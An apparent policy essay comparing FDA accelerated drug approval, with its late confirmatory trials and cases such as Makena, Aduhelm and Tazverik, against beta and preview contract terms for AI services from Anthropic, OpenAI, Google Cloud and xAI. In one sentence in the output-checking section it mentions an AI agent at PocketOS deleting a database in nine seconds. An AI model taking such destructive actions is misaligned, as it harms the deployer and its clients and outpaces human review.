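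A surrogate can mislead even if it closely tracks the disease. Fever accompanies infection, but a drug that only lowers the fever doesn't treat the infection. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a good surrogate must predict how the patient's outcome changes when a treatment changes the surrogate. Studies have shown that lowering LDL cholesterol, for example, reduces heart attacks and similar events, so the FDA accepts lower LDL cholesterol as grounds for traditional approval. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that have not yet been shown to predict outcomes in this way.

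Once the FDA approves the drug, the company can sell it at full price. In return, it promises to run a confirmatory trial. According to Laura Karas in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* (2025), the approval letter lists the studies the company owes, and since 2022 the FDA has had to specify conditions for them, which can include a target completion date. These trials are usually larger than the ones behind the approval. For 32 uses approved between 2009 and 2018, *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found a median of 520 patients in the confirmatory trials and 164 in the earlier ones.

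If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a traditional one. If it doesn't, or if the company fails to pursue the trial diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval but is not legally required to. The FDA approves each use of a drug separately, so a drug can lose its approval for breast cancer and keep it for other cancers.

Patients do not sign a research consent form, because they are taking an approved drug on prescription. Their doctor is supposed to explain the uncertainty. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that doctors often know little about a drug's approval status, or don't tell patients that trials are still testing whether it works. Karas argues that patients mostly can't see the risks of the pathway, so they can't be said to have accepted them voluntarily.

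### Approvals, conversions and overdue trials

The FDA's drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) found that half had converted to traditional approval, in a median time of 3.2 years. The authors, who worked for the drug company Amgen, call the programme largely successful. Their median leaves out drugs that were still waiting to convert.

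The HHS inspector general's 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, the latest by nearly 12. The 35 averaged about 20 months overdue, Medical Economics reported. Many of the other 69 were recent, since the FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, according to BioPharma Dive.

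A count of unfinished trials understates how often confirmatory trials run late, because a trial that finishes late drops out of the count. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study that also included completed trials, and more than half of them had missed the agreed date.

Outside cancer, drugs rarely lost accelerated approval when a confirmatory trial failed. Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022) examined 57 non-cancer drug uses that the FDA had given accelerated approval up to 2018, in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. Nine confirmatory trials had failed to show that the drug worked, but only one use had lost its approval for that reason, more than 11 years after the FDA granted it.

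Conversion to regular approval is also weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. In 19 of 46 uses, the drug had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, and results for another seven were not yet available. Of the conversions, 60% again relied on surrogate measures. A patient told that the FDA has confirmed a drug's benefit may still not know whether it prolongs life.

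### How many years of life the pathway has added

These delays must be weighed against the benefit to patients who got an effective drug sooner. Researchers at the consultancy Evidera, led by Ágnes Benedict, estimated that accelerated approval of cancer drugs between 2006 and 2022 gave about 911,000 US patients a total of some 263,000 additional years of life. Johnson & Johnson funded the study, *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, which covered 69 treatments with survival data.

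The researchers used trial results to project survival curves with and without each drug, then combined them with data on how many patients took it. Johnson & Johnson explains that they counted the benefit from accelerated approval until full approval and included drugs that later left the market. The result is a modeled estimate, which ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years under other assumptions. The central figure is equivalent to about three and a half months per patient.

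Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, built a similar model for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. They assumed that patients die at a constant rate, so half are alive at the median survival time and a quarter at twice that time. If the median is 12 months on the old treatment and 18 on the new one, then after two years 25% of patients on the old treatment are alive, compared with about 40% on the new one. The model adds up that gap month by month for every group of patients who started the drug early.

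The estimated gain was 76,164 life-years for about 179,000 patients, at an additional cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 uses studied accounted for 68% of the gain. About 31,000 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 life-years, or roughly 19 days each. For lymphoma, the model showed a net loss of life-years. Most patients received a drug for a use with no demonstrated survival benefit.

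Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, object to judging the pathway by the share of drugs that prolong life. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies fund. They point out that companies often run confirmatory trials in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, where a survival gain is harder to show, and that a drug that does no better than existing treatment may still work. These are fair points about individual drugs. But the pathway is meant to offer an advantage over existing treatment, and a drug that only matches existing treatment hasn't provided the advantage that justified its early approval.

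Both models also count all the benefit a good drug brings before its conversion to regular approval as a gain from accelerated approval, so a slower conversion makes the estimated gain larger. If trials would have finished sooner with the drug off the market, the true gain is smaller than either estimate. It is probably still large, because the few very effective drugs reached many patients, but the patients who took the other drugs do not share in it.

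### Why the trials run late

The first obstacle is recruitment. A confirmatory trial usually assigns some patients at random to a comparison group that does not get the new drug. Before approval, a patient may be able to get the drug only by joining the trial. After approval, a doctor can prescribe it, so a patient who wants it has little reason to risk being in the comparison group.

Pralatrexate (Folotyn), a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009, shows how late a confirmatory trial can be. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that no confirmatory trial was under way at approval, and that recruitment became harder as the drug became part of standard care. The company had also not determined a dose for combining it with other drugs, and the product changed owners in 2019. The confirmatory trial is now due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

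The company also has less to gain from a result once it is selling the drug. Suppose the drug earns $300 million a year and its maker privately expects the trial to fail. Each year of delay is then worth $300 million, plus whatever the company saves by recruiting slowly. A company that expects success has more reason to hurry, because insurers are more willing to pay for a drug with a confirmed benefit. Manufacturers interviewed for a study by Kaltenboeck and colleagues acknowledged the incentive but said that the vast majority of companies act in good faith.

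Drugs whose confirmatory evidence arrives late do tend to be weaker. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reports on a study in which cancer drugs converted to regular approval significantly faster if their confirmatory trials showed meaningful clinical benefit. This does not prove that companies stall, because a large benefit shows up in fewer patients and less time, so trials of good drugs would finish sooner even if every company worked equally hard. For a patient deciding whether to take a drug whose trial is years overdue, the link between delay and weak benefit matters more than its cause.

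Some companies cannot afford a confirmatory trial until their drug is approved. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for a rare genetic disease called Barth syndrome, planned to pay for its trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval.

Recruiting patients has no close counterpart in AI testing, but the incentive to delay does.

Until recently, a company could also expect to keep its approval long after a failed trial. Companies have usually given up an accelerated approval when the FDA asked. They have contested only three of its proposals to withdraw one, but those contests were slow. Genentech's appeal over Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months, after four trials had failed to show the expected benefit, and the Makena case took 30 months.

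### Makena

Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate) was a drug meant to reduce the risk of preterm birth in certain women. Its surrogate endpoint was a reduction in births before a particular week of pregnancy. Parents and doctors want a later birth because they expect a healthier baby, but the first trial did not establish that the drug improved babies' health.

FDA reviewers doubted both the surrogate endpoint and the trial, according to HHS OIG. The agency declined to approve the first application and recommended more trials, and the sponsor formally disputed the decision. In the second round, several reviewers still opposed approval because they were unsure a confirmatory trial was feasible. The statistical reviewer was also unconvinced by evidence from a single trial. In the third round, that reviewer agreed to leave most remaining concerns to the confirmatory trial, and the FDA approved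 the drug in 2011.

The trial finished in 2019, eight years after the drug went on sale and 64 months late. It found no clinical benefit and no reduction in early births, which had been the basis for the drug's approval. If the trial had stayed on schedule, its results would have come about three years after sales began.

The FDA then consulted an advisory committee of outside experts, which voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The sponsor refused to withdraw the drug voluntarily, arguing that it met a need nothing else did and that further study was necessary. In October 2020, the FDA announced plans to withdraw the approval, and the sponsor asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. A second committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and in April 2023 the FDA ended the approval of Makena and its generic versions.

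The drug had been on sale for 12 years, more than three of them after the trial had failed. The overdue trial and the contested withdrawal together account for nearly eight of those years. The first vote gives the sponsor's position some support, because almost half the experts were not ready to remove the drug in 2019. But under the rules of the time, only the sponsor benefited from that doubt. Pregnant women kept taking a drug with no confirmed benefit, and they or their insurers kept paying for it.

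### The reforms of December 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, now lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, so that the company recruits while the trial is still patients' main way to get the drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The Act also created a council inside the FDA to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent.

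A faster withdrawal procedure replaces the kind of hearing that Makena's sponsor waited two years for. The FDA must give the company notice and reasons, take public comments, and allow a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy. It must also consult an advisory committee if the company asks. The first contested withdrawal under the new procedure, of the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months.

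The FDA has since issued guidance on how it will use these powers. It regards a trial as under way if enrolment has begun, a diligent company could realistically meet the completion date, and there is evidence of progress towards it. The guidance also requires the label's section on approved uses to describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit. This gives doctors the information, but no rule ensures that it reaches the patient.

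The FDA can still make exceptions. It approved Stealth's drug for Barth syndrome in September 2025, although the company did not have to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial until early 2026. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have the disease, and a strict rule might have kept the drug from all of them. For a common disease, the same exception would expose thousands of people to a drug whose benefit has not been confirmed.

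#### Whether the delays have shortened

Cancer drugs with accelerated approval now reach full approval or withdrawal sooner than they once did. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since.

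Most of the later period came before the Act, so the reforms can't explain most of the improvement. The FDA's cancer centre had begun its own review of overdue approvals in 2021. The averages may also make recent years look better than they were, because they leave out drugs that have neither won full approval nor been withdrawn, such as one approved in 2022 whose trial is going badly. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 34 of the 166 cancer uses approved between 1992 and 2022 were still unresolved in August 2024.

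Some evidence supports the requirement to start confirmatory trials early. In the study that Healio describes, drugs with a confirmatory trial under way at approval converted to regular approval faster than those without one. But well-organised companies with promising drugs may be the ones that start early, which could explain part of the difference.

The FDA can still choose to move slowly, as it did with Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease. In 2024, confirmatory trials failed to show that the drug reduced deaths or liver transplants, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused to convert the accelerated approval to full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, partly because patients on the drug had done better than untreated patients outside the trials. In 2025, the FDA found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer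 to withdraw the drug, and the manufacturer did so.

### Aduhelm and the inspector general's review

Finishing a confirmatory trial on time does not help much if the original approval was a mistake. Two large trials of identical design had already tested whether Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, slowed mental decline. One was positive and the other was not. The FDA's advisory committee voted heavily against accepting the positive trial as evidence that the drug worked.

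The FDA then approved the drug in June 2021 on a surrogate, the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain, without asking the committee to vote on accelerated approval. Three of its members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. In 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in certain clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended its confirmatory trial, so nobody will learn from that trial whether the drug worked. Lecanemab, which also removes plaques, slowed mental decline in its confirmatory trial and gained traditional approval in 2023, so the surrogate had some value.

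In its January 2025 review, the HHS inspector general's office studied the files of 24 accelerated approvals to see whether other drugs had similar problems. It chose ten because people it interviewed were worried about them and drew the other 14 at random, so its findings cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole pathway. Three of the approvals raised concerns: those of Aduhelm, Makena and eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

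Boys with Duchenne cannot make enough working dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and they die of the disease. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, was meant to restore a shortened form of the protein. Key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% of normal might predict a benefit, but the trials showed less than 1%. The review team recommended rejection, but the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled the team in 2016, arguing among other things that Sarepta would otherwise run out of money for research. By 2024, the confirmatory trial, originally due in 2021, had still not shown that the drug worked.

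The decision also lowered the standard for later drugs. The FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs, two of them from Sarepta, based on similar effects on the same surrogate. One reviewer saw no clear evidence that the effect was large enough but felt bound by the earlier approvals. In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its Duchenne drugs. After 96 weeks, patients who took them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on a placebo.

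HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define circumstances in which its new council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change. The FDA therefore still decides whether the council advises on a disputed application. It accepted a second recommendation, to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

### Elevidys and Tazverik: harms that emerged after approval

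A surrogate endpoint predicts benefit but gives no information about harm. A trial large enough to show a change in the surrogate may also be far too small to reveal a rare injury.

Sarepta's Elevidys is a gene therapy that also aims to give Duchenne patients a shortened dystrophin. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk, and it cost $3.2 million per patient. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and children on placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. Some secondary measures, such as the time a child took to stand up, improved, and families argued that these mattered to them. The FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval anyway and added an accelerated approval for patients who could no longer walk.

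Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the treatment, instead of proposing withdrawal through its published procedure. Parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency let shipments resume for patients who can still walk. By then, doctors had treated nearly 1,000 patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the risks has grown faster than knowledge of the benefits, so families still can't weigh the two.

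Stopping shipments protected only patients who had not yet had the treatment. A gene therapy is a single, irreversible dose, so it needs stronger evidence before its first sale than a pill that a patient can stop taking. The new withdrawal procedure also covers only accelerated approvals, so it no longer applied to the part of the approval that had been converted to traditional approval.

The confirmatory trial for Tazverik, a cancer pill from the French company Ipsen, worked as a safety check. The FDA approved the drug in January 2020 for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, and that June for follicular lymphoma. It based the sarcoma approval on evidence that tumours shrank in 15% of 62 patients, according to OncLive (2026). Doctors already knew that 1.7% of patients on the drug developed a second cancer.

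The confirmatory trial in lymphoma compared two standard drugs plus Tazverik with the same two drugs alone. By 6 March 2026, 18 of the 318 patients on Tazverik (5.7%) had developed new blood cancers, and nobody in the comparison group had, according to the FDA alert. Three of the 18 had died. The committee monitoring the trial recommended that all patients stop taking the drug at once. On 9 March, Ipsen withdrew it from all its markets for both uses (Ipsen, 2026). The FDA formally ended the approval on 22 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026). It used the expedited procedure, according to Govly's *FDA Withdrawal of Approval for TAZVERIK (Tazemetostat) Tablet, 200 mg* (2026).

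Ordinary monitoring would probably have taken longer to find this. Chemotherapy can also cause blood cancers years later, so a doctor who saw one case in a lymphoma patient could easily have blamed earlier treatment. The comparison group ruled that explanation out. The early trials were too small to show the difference. Among 62 patients, a rate of 1.7% means about one case and a rate of 5.7% means three or four, a gap that chance could hide. A short trial would also have missed most of the affected patients, who had been taking the drug for one to three years.

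The trial tested Tazverik only in combination, so it can't show how often the drug causes these cancers on its own, which is how sarcoma patients took it. Ipsen withdrew the drug for them as well, so they lost a treatment because of a risk measured in other patients. The decision is easy to defend, because the cancers the drug can cause are often fatal and it shrank few tumours. But patients had been able to buy it for six years before anyone knew its main danger.

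### Who paid for the delays

Patients bore the physical harm, and in most cases nobody compensated them. Karas calls a drug with serious side effects and no benefit a "toxic placebo". Naci and colleagues estimate that 17% of the Medicare patients in their study took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and that the share reached about 26% in 2020. Patients also lost time they might have spent on another treatment, and many paid part of the drug's price themselves.

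Participants in a trial have a committee that watches the results as they come in and can stop the treatment. Patients who take the same drug on prescription have no such committee, although they face the same risks and usually outnumber the participants.

Insurers paid most of the money. HHS OIG estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials. This money was not necessarily all wasted, because some of those drugs may yet prove effective. Naci and colleagues put the additional cost to Medicare of uses that later lost their approval at $2.9 billion. Taxes and premiums finance insurance, so the public ultimately shares this loss.

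Some insurers have responded by refusing to pay. Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. This protects its members from paying for drugs that don't work, but it also withholds drugs that do during the period when the pathway was supposed to make them available. Other insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they would prefer a drug's price to reflect the evidence available at launch until its confirmatory trial is complete.

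Sponsors pay for the confirmatory trial and lose future sales if it fails, but no general rule requires them to refund what they have already earned from the drug. Ipsen told investors that withdrawing Tazverik would not affect its financial guidance. If a drug eventually fails, its sponsor has therefore usually done better financially the longer the drug was on the market.

Karas proposes a fund for patients injured by drugs that later lose their accelerated approval. The money would come from the fees companies pay the FDA and from compulsory contributions by the makers of the withdrawn drugs. The fund would cover medical costs, lost wages, and the price the patient paid for the drug. It would also cover pain and suffering, which the federal fund for COVID-19 vaccine injuries excludes. A charge payable only on withdrawal could give a company another reason to delay a bad result. A contribution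 that grew with each year on the market would avoid this.

### Lawsuits after approval

Patients injured by an approved drug can sue its maker, but only under ordinary state tort law. Drug companies have argued that FDA approval should shield them from these suits, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected that argument for most cases.

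Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method the clinic used. A jury found the warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the jury and the FDA, which had approved the label. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because FDA rules allow a company to strengthen a warning before seeking approval. A company can use Wyeth's defence only if there is clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning.

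Accelerated approval carries no special immunity, so the same rule applies. The rule gives a company a reason to act on the results of its confirmatory trial, since it can expect lawsuits if it learns of a higher risk and doesn't change the label. But the rule helps few of the patients this pathway harms. Someone who developed leukaemia on Tazverik would probably have to show that Ipsen knew, or should have known, about the higher rate before it warned doctors. A woman who took Makena and gave birth early could hardly show that the drug caused the early birth, and she is unlikely to have an injury claim just because the drug didn't work.

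A patient's right to sue can also depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed a brand-name drug or a generic. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue the maker of a generic under state law for an inadequate warning, because a generic must carry the same label as the brand-name drug and its maker cannot change that label on its own. Makena had generic versions, so two women with the same injury could have had different rights to sue.

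For medical devices, by contrast, Congress passed a statute in 1976 that forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the statute barred the claims he and his wife had brought over the catheter's design and labelling, because the FDA had examined that device in detail and approved it, and a jury verdict against the design would have amounted to an additional state requirement.

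This protection covers only devices that have passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Most devices reach the market by a less demanding route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that reaching the market this way generally does not block lawsuits. Patients can still sue over a fully approved device if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty. The FDA regulates some AI diagnostic software as a medical device, so whether an injured patient can sue its maker depends partly on which route the software took to market.

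## Contract terms for beta and preview AI services

Most AI models go on sale without a regulator's approval, so the contract between developer and deployer settles much of what FDA rules settle for drugs. A deployer accepts the developer's standard terms by clicking a button, signing an order form or starting to use the service. For a beta or preview service, a special clause replaces some of those terms with ones that favour the developer more.

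The developer decides what counts as a beta. OpenAI applies its clause to any service it labels alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover services in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". Neither definition mentions a safety evaluation, so a model can be on general release while some of its safety tests are still running, and a fully tested feature can stay in preview because its interface may change.

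Developers revise these terms often, so later versions may have replaced the ones compared here. Anthropic's terms were online in November 2026 without an effective date, and Google Cloud's preview terms, also undated, were online in September 2026. OpenAI updated its rules for particular services on 13 November 2026, but the version of its main business contract used here dates from May 2025. xAI's business agreement dates from April 2025.

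### Permitted uses

In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) barred customers from using an AI preview "for commercial or production purposes" and from disclosing its output to a third party, unless Google gave written permission. Production use means relying on a service in live business. A customer that followed these rules would have exposed few outsiders to the preview's faults, because the output would have stayed inside the firm.

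By April 2026, Google Cloud had lifted both bans for 12 models on its platform for building AI applications, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, as they appeared online in September, extend the exemption to 15 named models and to paid AI previews in general on that platform. A business can now sell a product built on one of these previews, although Google still calls the model unfinished.

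OpenAI and Anthropic do not forbid commercial use of their betas. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe testing and evaluation as the purpose of a beta without ruling out other purposes. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, stated that beta services "are not suitable for production use". The current terms soften this to "may not be suitable", which leaves the deployer to decide whether a beta is suitable.

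Google also runs a programme in which business customers apply to test unreleased products. Google Cloud's agreement for the programme prohibits high-risk activities and generally restricts government customers to test data. These rules limit the possible damage, whereas a warning about production use works only if the deployer heeds it.

### Warranties, indemnities and liability caps

A service offered "as is" comes with no warranty, meaning no promise that it will work as described. OpenAI and xAI ordinarily promise that their services will match the documentation, but not for betas. OpenAI also does not promise that customers' data will be secure or will not be lost. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* warns that a beta could corrupt or destroy data.

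Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ordinarily indemnify customers against claims that their services infringe someone's intellectual property, such as a photographer's copyright claim over a generated image, but not against claims for injuries or business losses. Anthropic and OpenAI withdraw this indemnity for betas.

Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to the lesser of $1,000 and the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that has paid $5 million can recover at most $1,000. OpenAI accepts no liability for betas. ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the same exclusion in the version of OpenAI's business terms dated 1 January 2026. In its test programme, Google excludes even direct damages for customers outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, whose only remedy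 is to leave the programme.

For finished services, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI generally cap their liability at the previous 12 months' fees. Google Cloud's ordinary terms cap liability for free services at $5,000, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic would owe at most $1,000 for a beta, even one that the customer pays for.

### Checking outputs and informing users

All four developers leave much of the checking to the deployer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. OpenAI has a similar rule, and also requires users to set limits on features that act on their behalf and to review what those features do. Users may find this hard when an agent acts as quickly as the one at PocketOS, which deleted a database in nine seconds.

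xAI requires customers to assess the accuracy of outputs but prohibits them from using tools to benchmark its services. A deployer can check individual answers, but a systematic test of how often the model fails might breach the contract.

Anthropic also requires deployers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. But neither Anthropic's beta clause nor OpenAI's requires deployers to tell users that a feature is in beta. A hospital could warn patients that its chatbot makes mistakes without telling them that it runs on a preview service.

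| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses of a beta | Commercial use allowed, with a warning that the beta may not suit production | Offered for testing and evaluation; no express ban on commercial use | Testing only, except for listed and paid previews on one platform | Left to separate beta terms |
| Warranty | None | None | None in the test programme | None |
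| Indemnity | None from Anthropic | None from OpenAI; the deployer covers claims about its own applications and content | None from Google in the test programme; the deployer covers claims arising from its use | Left to separate beta terms |
| Liability cap | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | No liability | Test programme: no damages outside the EEA and Switzerland | Use is at the customer's own risk; separate terms apply |
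| Who informs end users | The deployer, about unreliable factual statements | The deployer, where it needs their consent to provide the service | Test programme: the deployer, about the use of their data | The deployer, through its own terms of use and privacy policy |
| Who checks outputs | The deployer | The deployer | Test programme: the deployer must protect itself and others from risks | The deployer, with human review where appropriate |
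| Confidentiality | Covers Anthropic's non-public information | Covers OpenAI's non-public information; public statements about the relationship need permission | No disclosure of outputs to third parties, with the same exceptions as for commercial use | Covers the beta itself |

### Who pays for a $2 million loss

Suppose a software firm, the deployer, pays a developer $200,000 a year and turns on a preview feature. The feature corrupts a client's records, and the client loses $2 million. Assume the client can recover the full amount from the deployer.

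If a deployer loses $2 million, it can recover $1,000 under Anthropic's beta terms and nothing under OpenAI's, and it bears the rest of the loss itself.

If the feature were a finished service, either developer's liability would normally be capped at $200,000, so the deployer would still bear at least $1.8 million. It might not recover even the $200,000, because both developers exclude "consequential" damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from the fault. Anthropic's list of excluded losses includes lost profits and lost data. The developer would probably argue that the deployer's debt to its client is a consequential loss. The intellectual property indemnity would not help, because the client is not alleging infringement.

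In this example, the beta label usually costs the deployer no more than $200,000, a tenth of the loss. A deployer that waits for general release gets a better-tested product, but the developer still promises to pay for very little of the harm.

The deployer could lose much more because of the beta label if the developer had been grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a test that showed the feature destroying data. OpenAI's ordinary cap does not apply to gross negligence, so the deployer could ordinarily claim the full $2 million. But the beta clause overrides the rest of the agreement, and as worded, it would leave the deployer with nothing. Anthropic's ordinary cap has no exception for gross negligence.

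The deployer may have limited its own liability too. If its contract with the client caps that liability at $500,000, the client bears $1.5 million of a $2 million loss, even though it knew less about the feature than the other two companies did. Under Anthropic's beta terms, the deployer bears $499,000 and Anthropic $1,000.

### What the terms cannot do

The developer's liability cap does not bind the client, which could sue the developer for negligence. Courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, but that limit would not apply to a patient with a physical injury.

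The developer may be able to pass the cost back to the deployer. Under the May 2025 contract, an OpenAI customer must indemnify OpenAI for third-party claims related to the customer's applications, inputs or outputs, and the liability cap does not apply to this promise. If the client won $2 million from OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the deployer for all of it. OpenAI might not succeed, because courts tend to want explicit wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. If the deployer was insolvent, OpenAI would bear the loss and the client would still have its money. The client therefore benefits from being able to sue a large developer, even if the deployer is supposed to reimburse it.

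In Google's test programme, the customer must cover any third-party claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's use of the product. Anthropic has a narrower requirement, under which customers must cover claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

A contract also cannot override mandatory law, and several of the disclaimers apply only as far as the law permits. California law, which governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with American customers, does not let a company disclaim liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In the European Union, a contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under product liability law. European law may explain why Google's test programme keeps its ordinary liability limit for customers in the EEA and Switzerland but excludes damages for everyone else.

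Consumers have further protection under EU law. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six consumer AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from an EU consumer's position. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality, for both paid and free accounts, and made users solely responsible for outputs. The researchers consider such terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, though a court would have to decide. A hospital or software firm generally cannot use these consumer rules because it buys the service as a business.

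### A click compared with informed consent

A deployer that accepts beta terms can stop using the service at any time, as a patient on expanded access can stop treatment, but it learns much less about the risks. Anthropic's clause is the same for every beta, from a new voice to an agent that can move money. The clause does not list the unfinished tests or the faults Anthropic knows about, and it does not require Anthropic to tell customers what later tests find.

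OpenAI's contract is more informative on one point, disclosing that betas have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. A hospital could respond by keeping patient records out of a beta. If the contract made a similar disclosure about safety tests and listed those still running, customers who click to accept it would be closer to giving informed consent.

A medical research consent form may not waive a patient's right to sue for negligence (21 CFR 50.20), but Anthropic's liability limits expressly cover negligence. Such limits are easier to justify between companies than between a doctor and a dying patient, because a company can buy insurance, negotiate or wait.

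Many people who click to accept the terms have not read them. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that consumers often skip terms because they are long and confusing, and the six services they studied had 21 documents between them. A large business may have a lawyer read the terms, but an engineer who turns on a beta feature may not ask one. Even a well-informed manager can consent only for the company, not for its patients or clients.

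### Confidentiality and the reporting of harm

A deployer can always report a fault to the developer. It may be less free to warn other deployers, researchers or the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so the customer can publish a harmful answer without breaching the confidentiality clause. The clause can still bar the customer from publishing what the developer shared in confidence, such as a list of the preview's known faults. OpenAI also forbids either party to make public statements about their relationship without written permission. Other hospitals would most need to know whose model was involved in an accident, but a hospital that described one might have to leave that out.

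The restrictions at xAI and Google can stop customers from disclosing a fault. xAI treats the whole beta as confidential, so a customer that described how the beta failed could breach the agreement. Google Cloud bans customers from disclosing outputs unless the preview is exempt, so a customer would need permission to show a harmful output to an incident database, or even to the client harmed by it.

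Anthropic and OpenAI allow customers to disclose confidential information when the law requires it, so their contracts do not block mandatory reports to regulators. This exception does not cover a deployer that wants to warn others voluntarily. Under expanded access, by contrast, reporting harm is mandatory.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Competitors could learn from an unreleased product, and publishing a security flaw before it is fixed could help attackers. These reasons justify withholding technical details for a time, but they are weak grounds for withholding information about an injury from the injured person or a regulator. Developers could add an exception for reports of harm and still protect their product plans. It is hard to measure how often the current confidentiality clauses prevent a report, because there is no record when a deployer decides not to make one.

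Under its contract terms, Anthropic may keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for safety when they use models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it had agreed not to retain their data. These reviews could reveal a fault that no single customer would notice, but the clause does not require Anthropic to carry them out or share the results.

### The case for these terms

The argument for a low liability cap is that the deployer knows how much it could lose if the AI fails. Suppose a preview has a 1% chance of failing badly for any customer. One firm uses it to draft internal notes and could lose $10,000, so its expected loss is $100. Another uses it to process clients' payments and could lose $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. A developer that covered every loss but could not tell the two firms apart would have to charge each about $10,050 extra, which the first firm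 would probably refuse to pay. With a low cap, each firm bears its own losses above the cap, so the second has a strong reason to keep the preview away from payments.

In Anthropic's ordinary contract, both parties agree that the liability limits are an "essential basis of the bargain". The customer pays less than it would for a service that came with insurance. The limits protect the customer as well as Anthropic, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones. At OpenAI, for example, a signed order form takes precedence over the standard terms. Disclaimers are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas counts a similar provision at 281 of the 343 platforms it follows, although its category also includes disclaimers about other companies' content.

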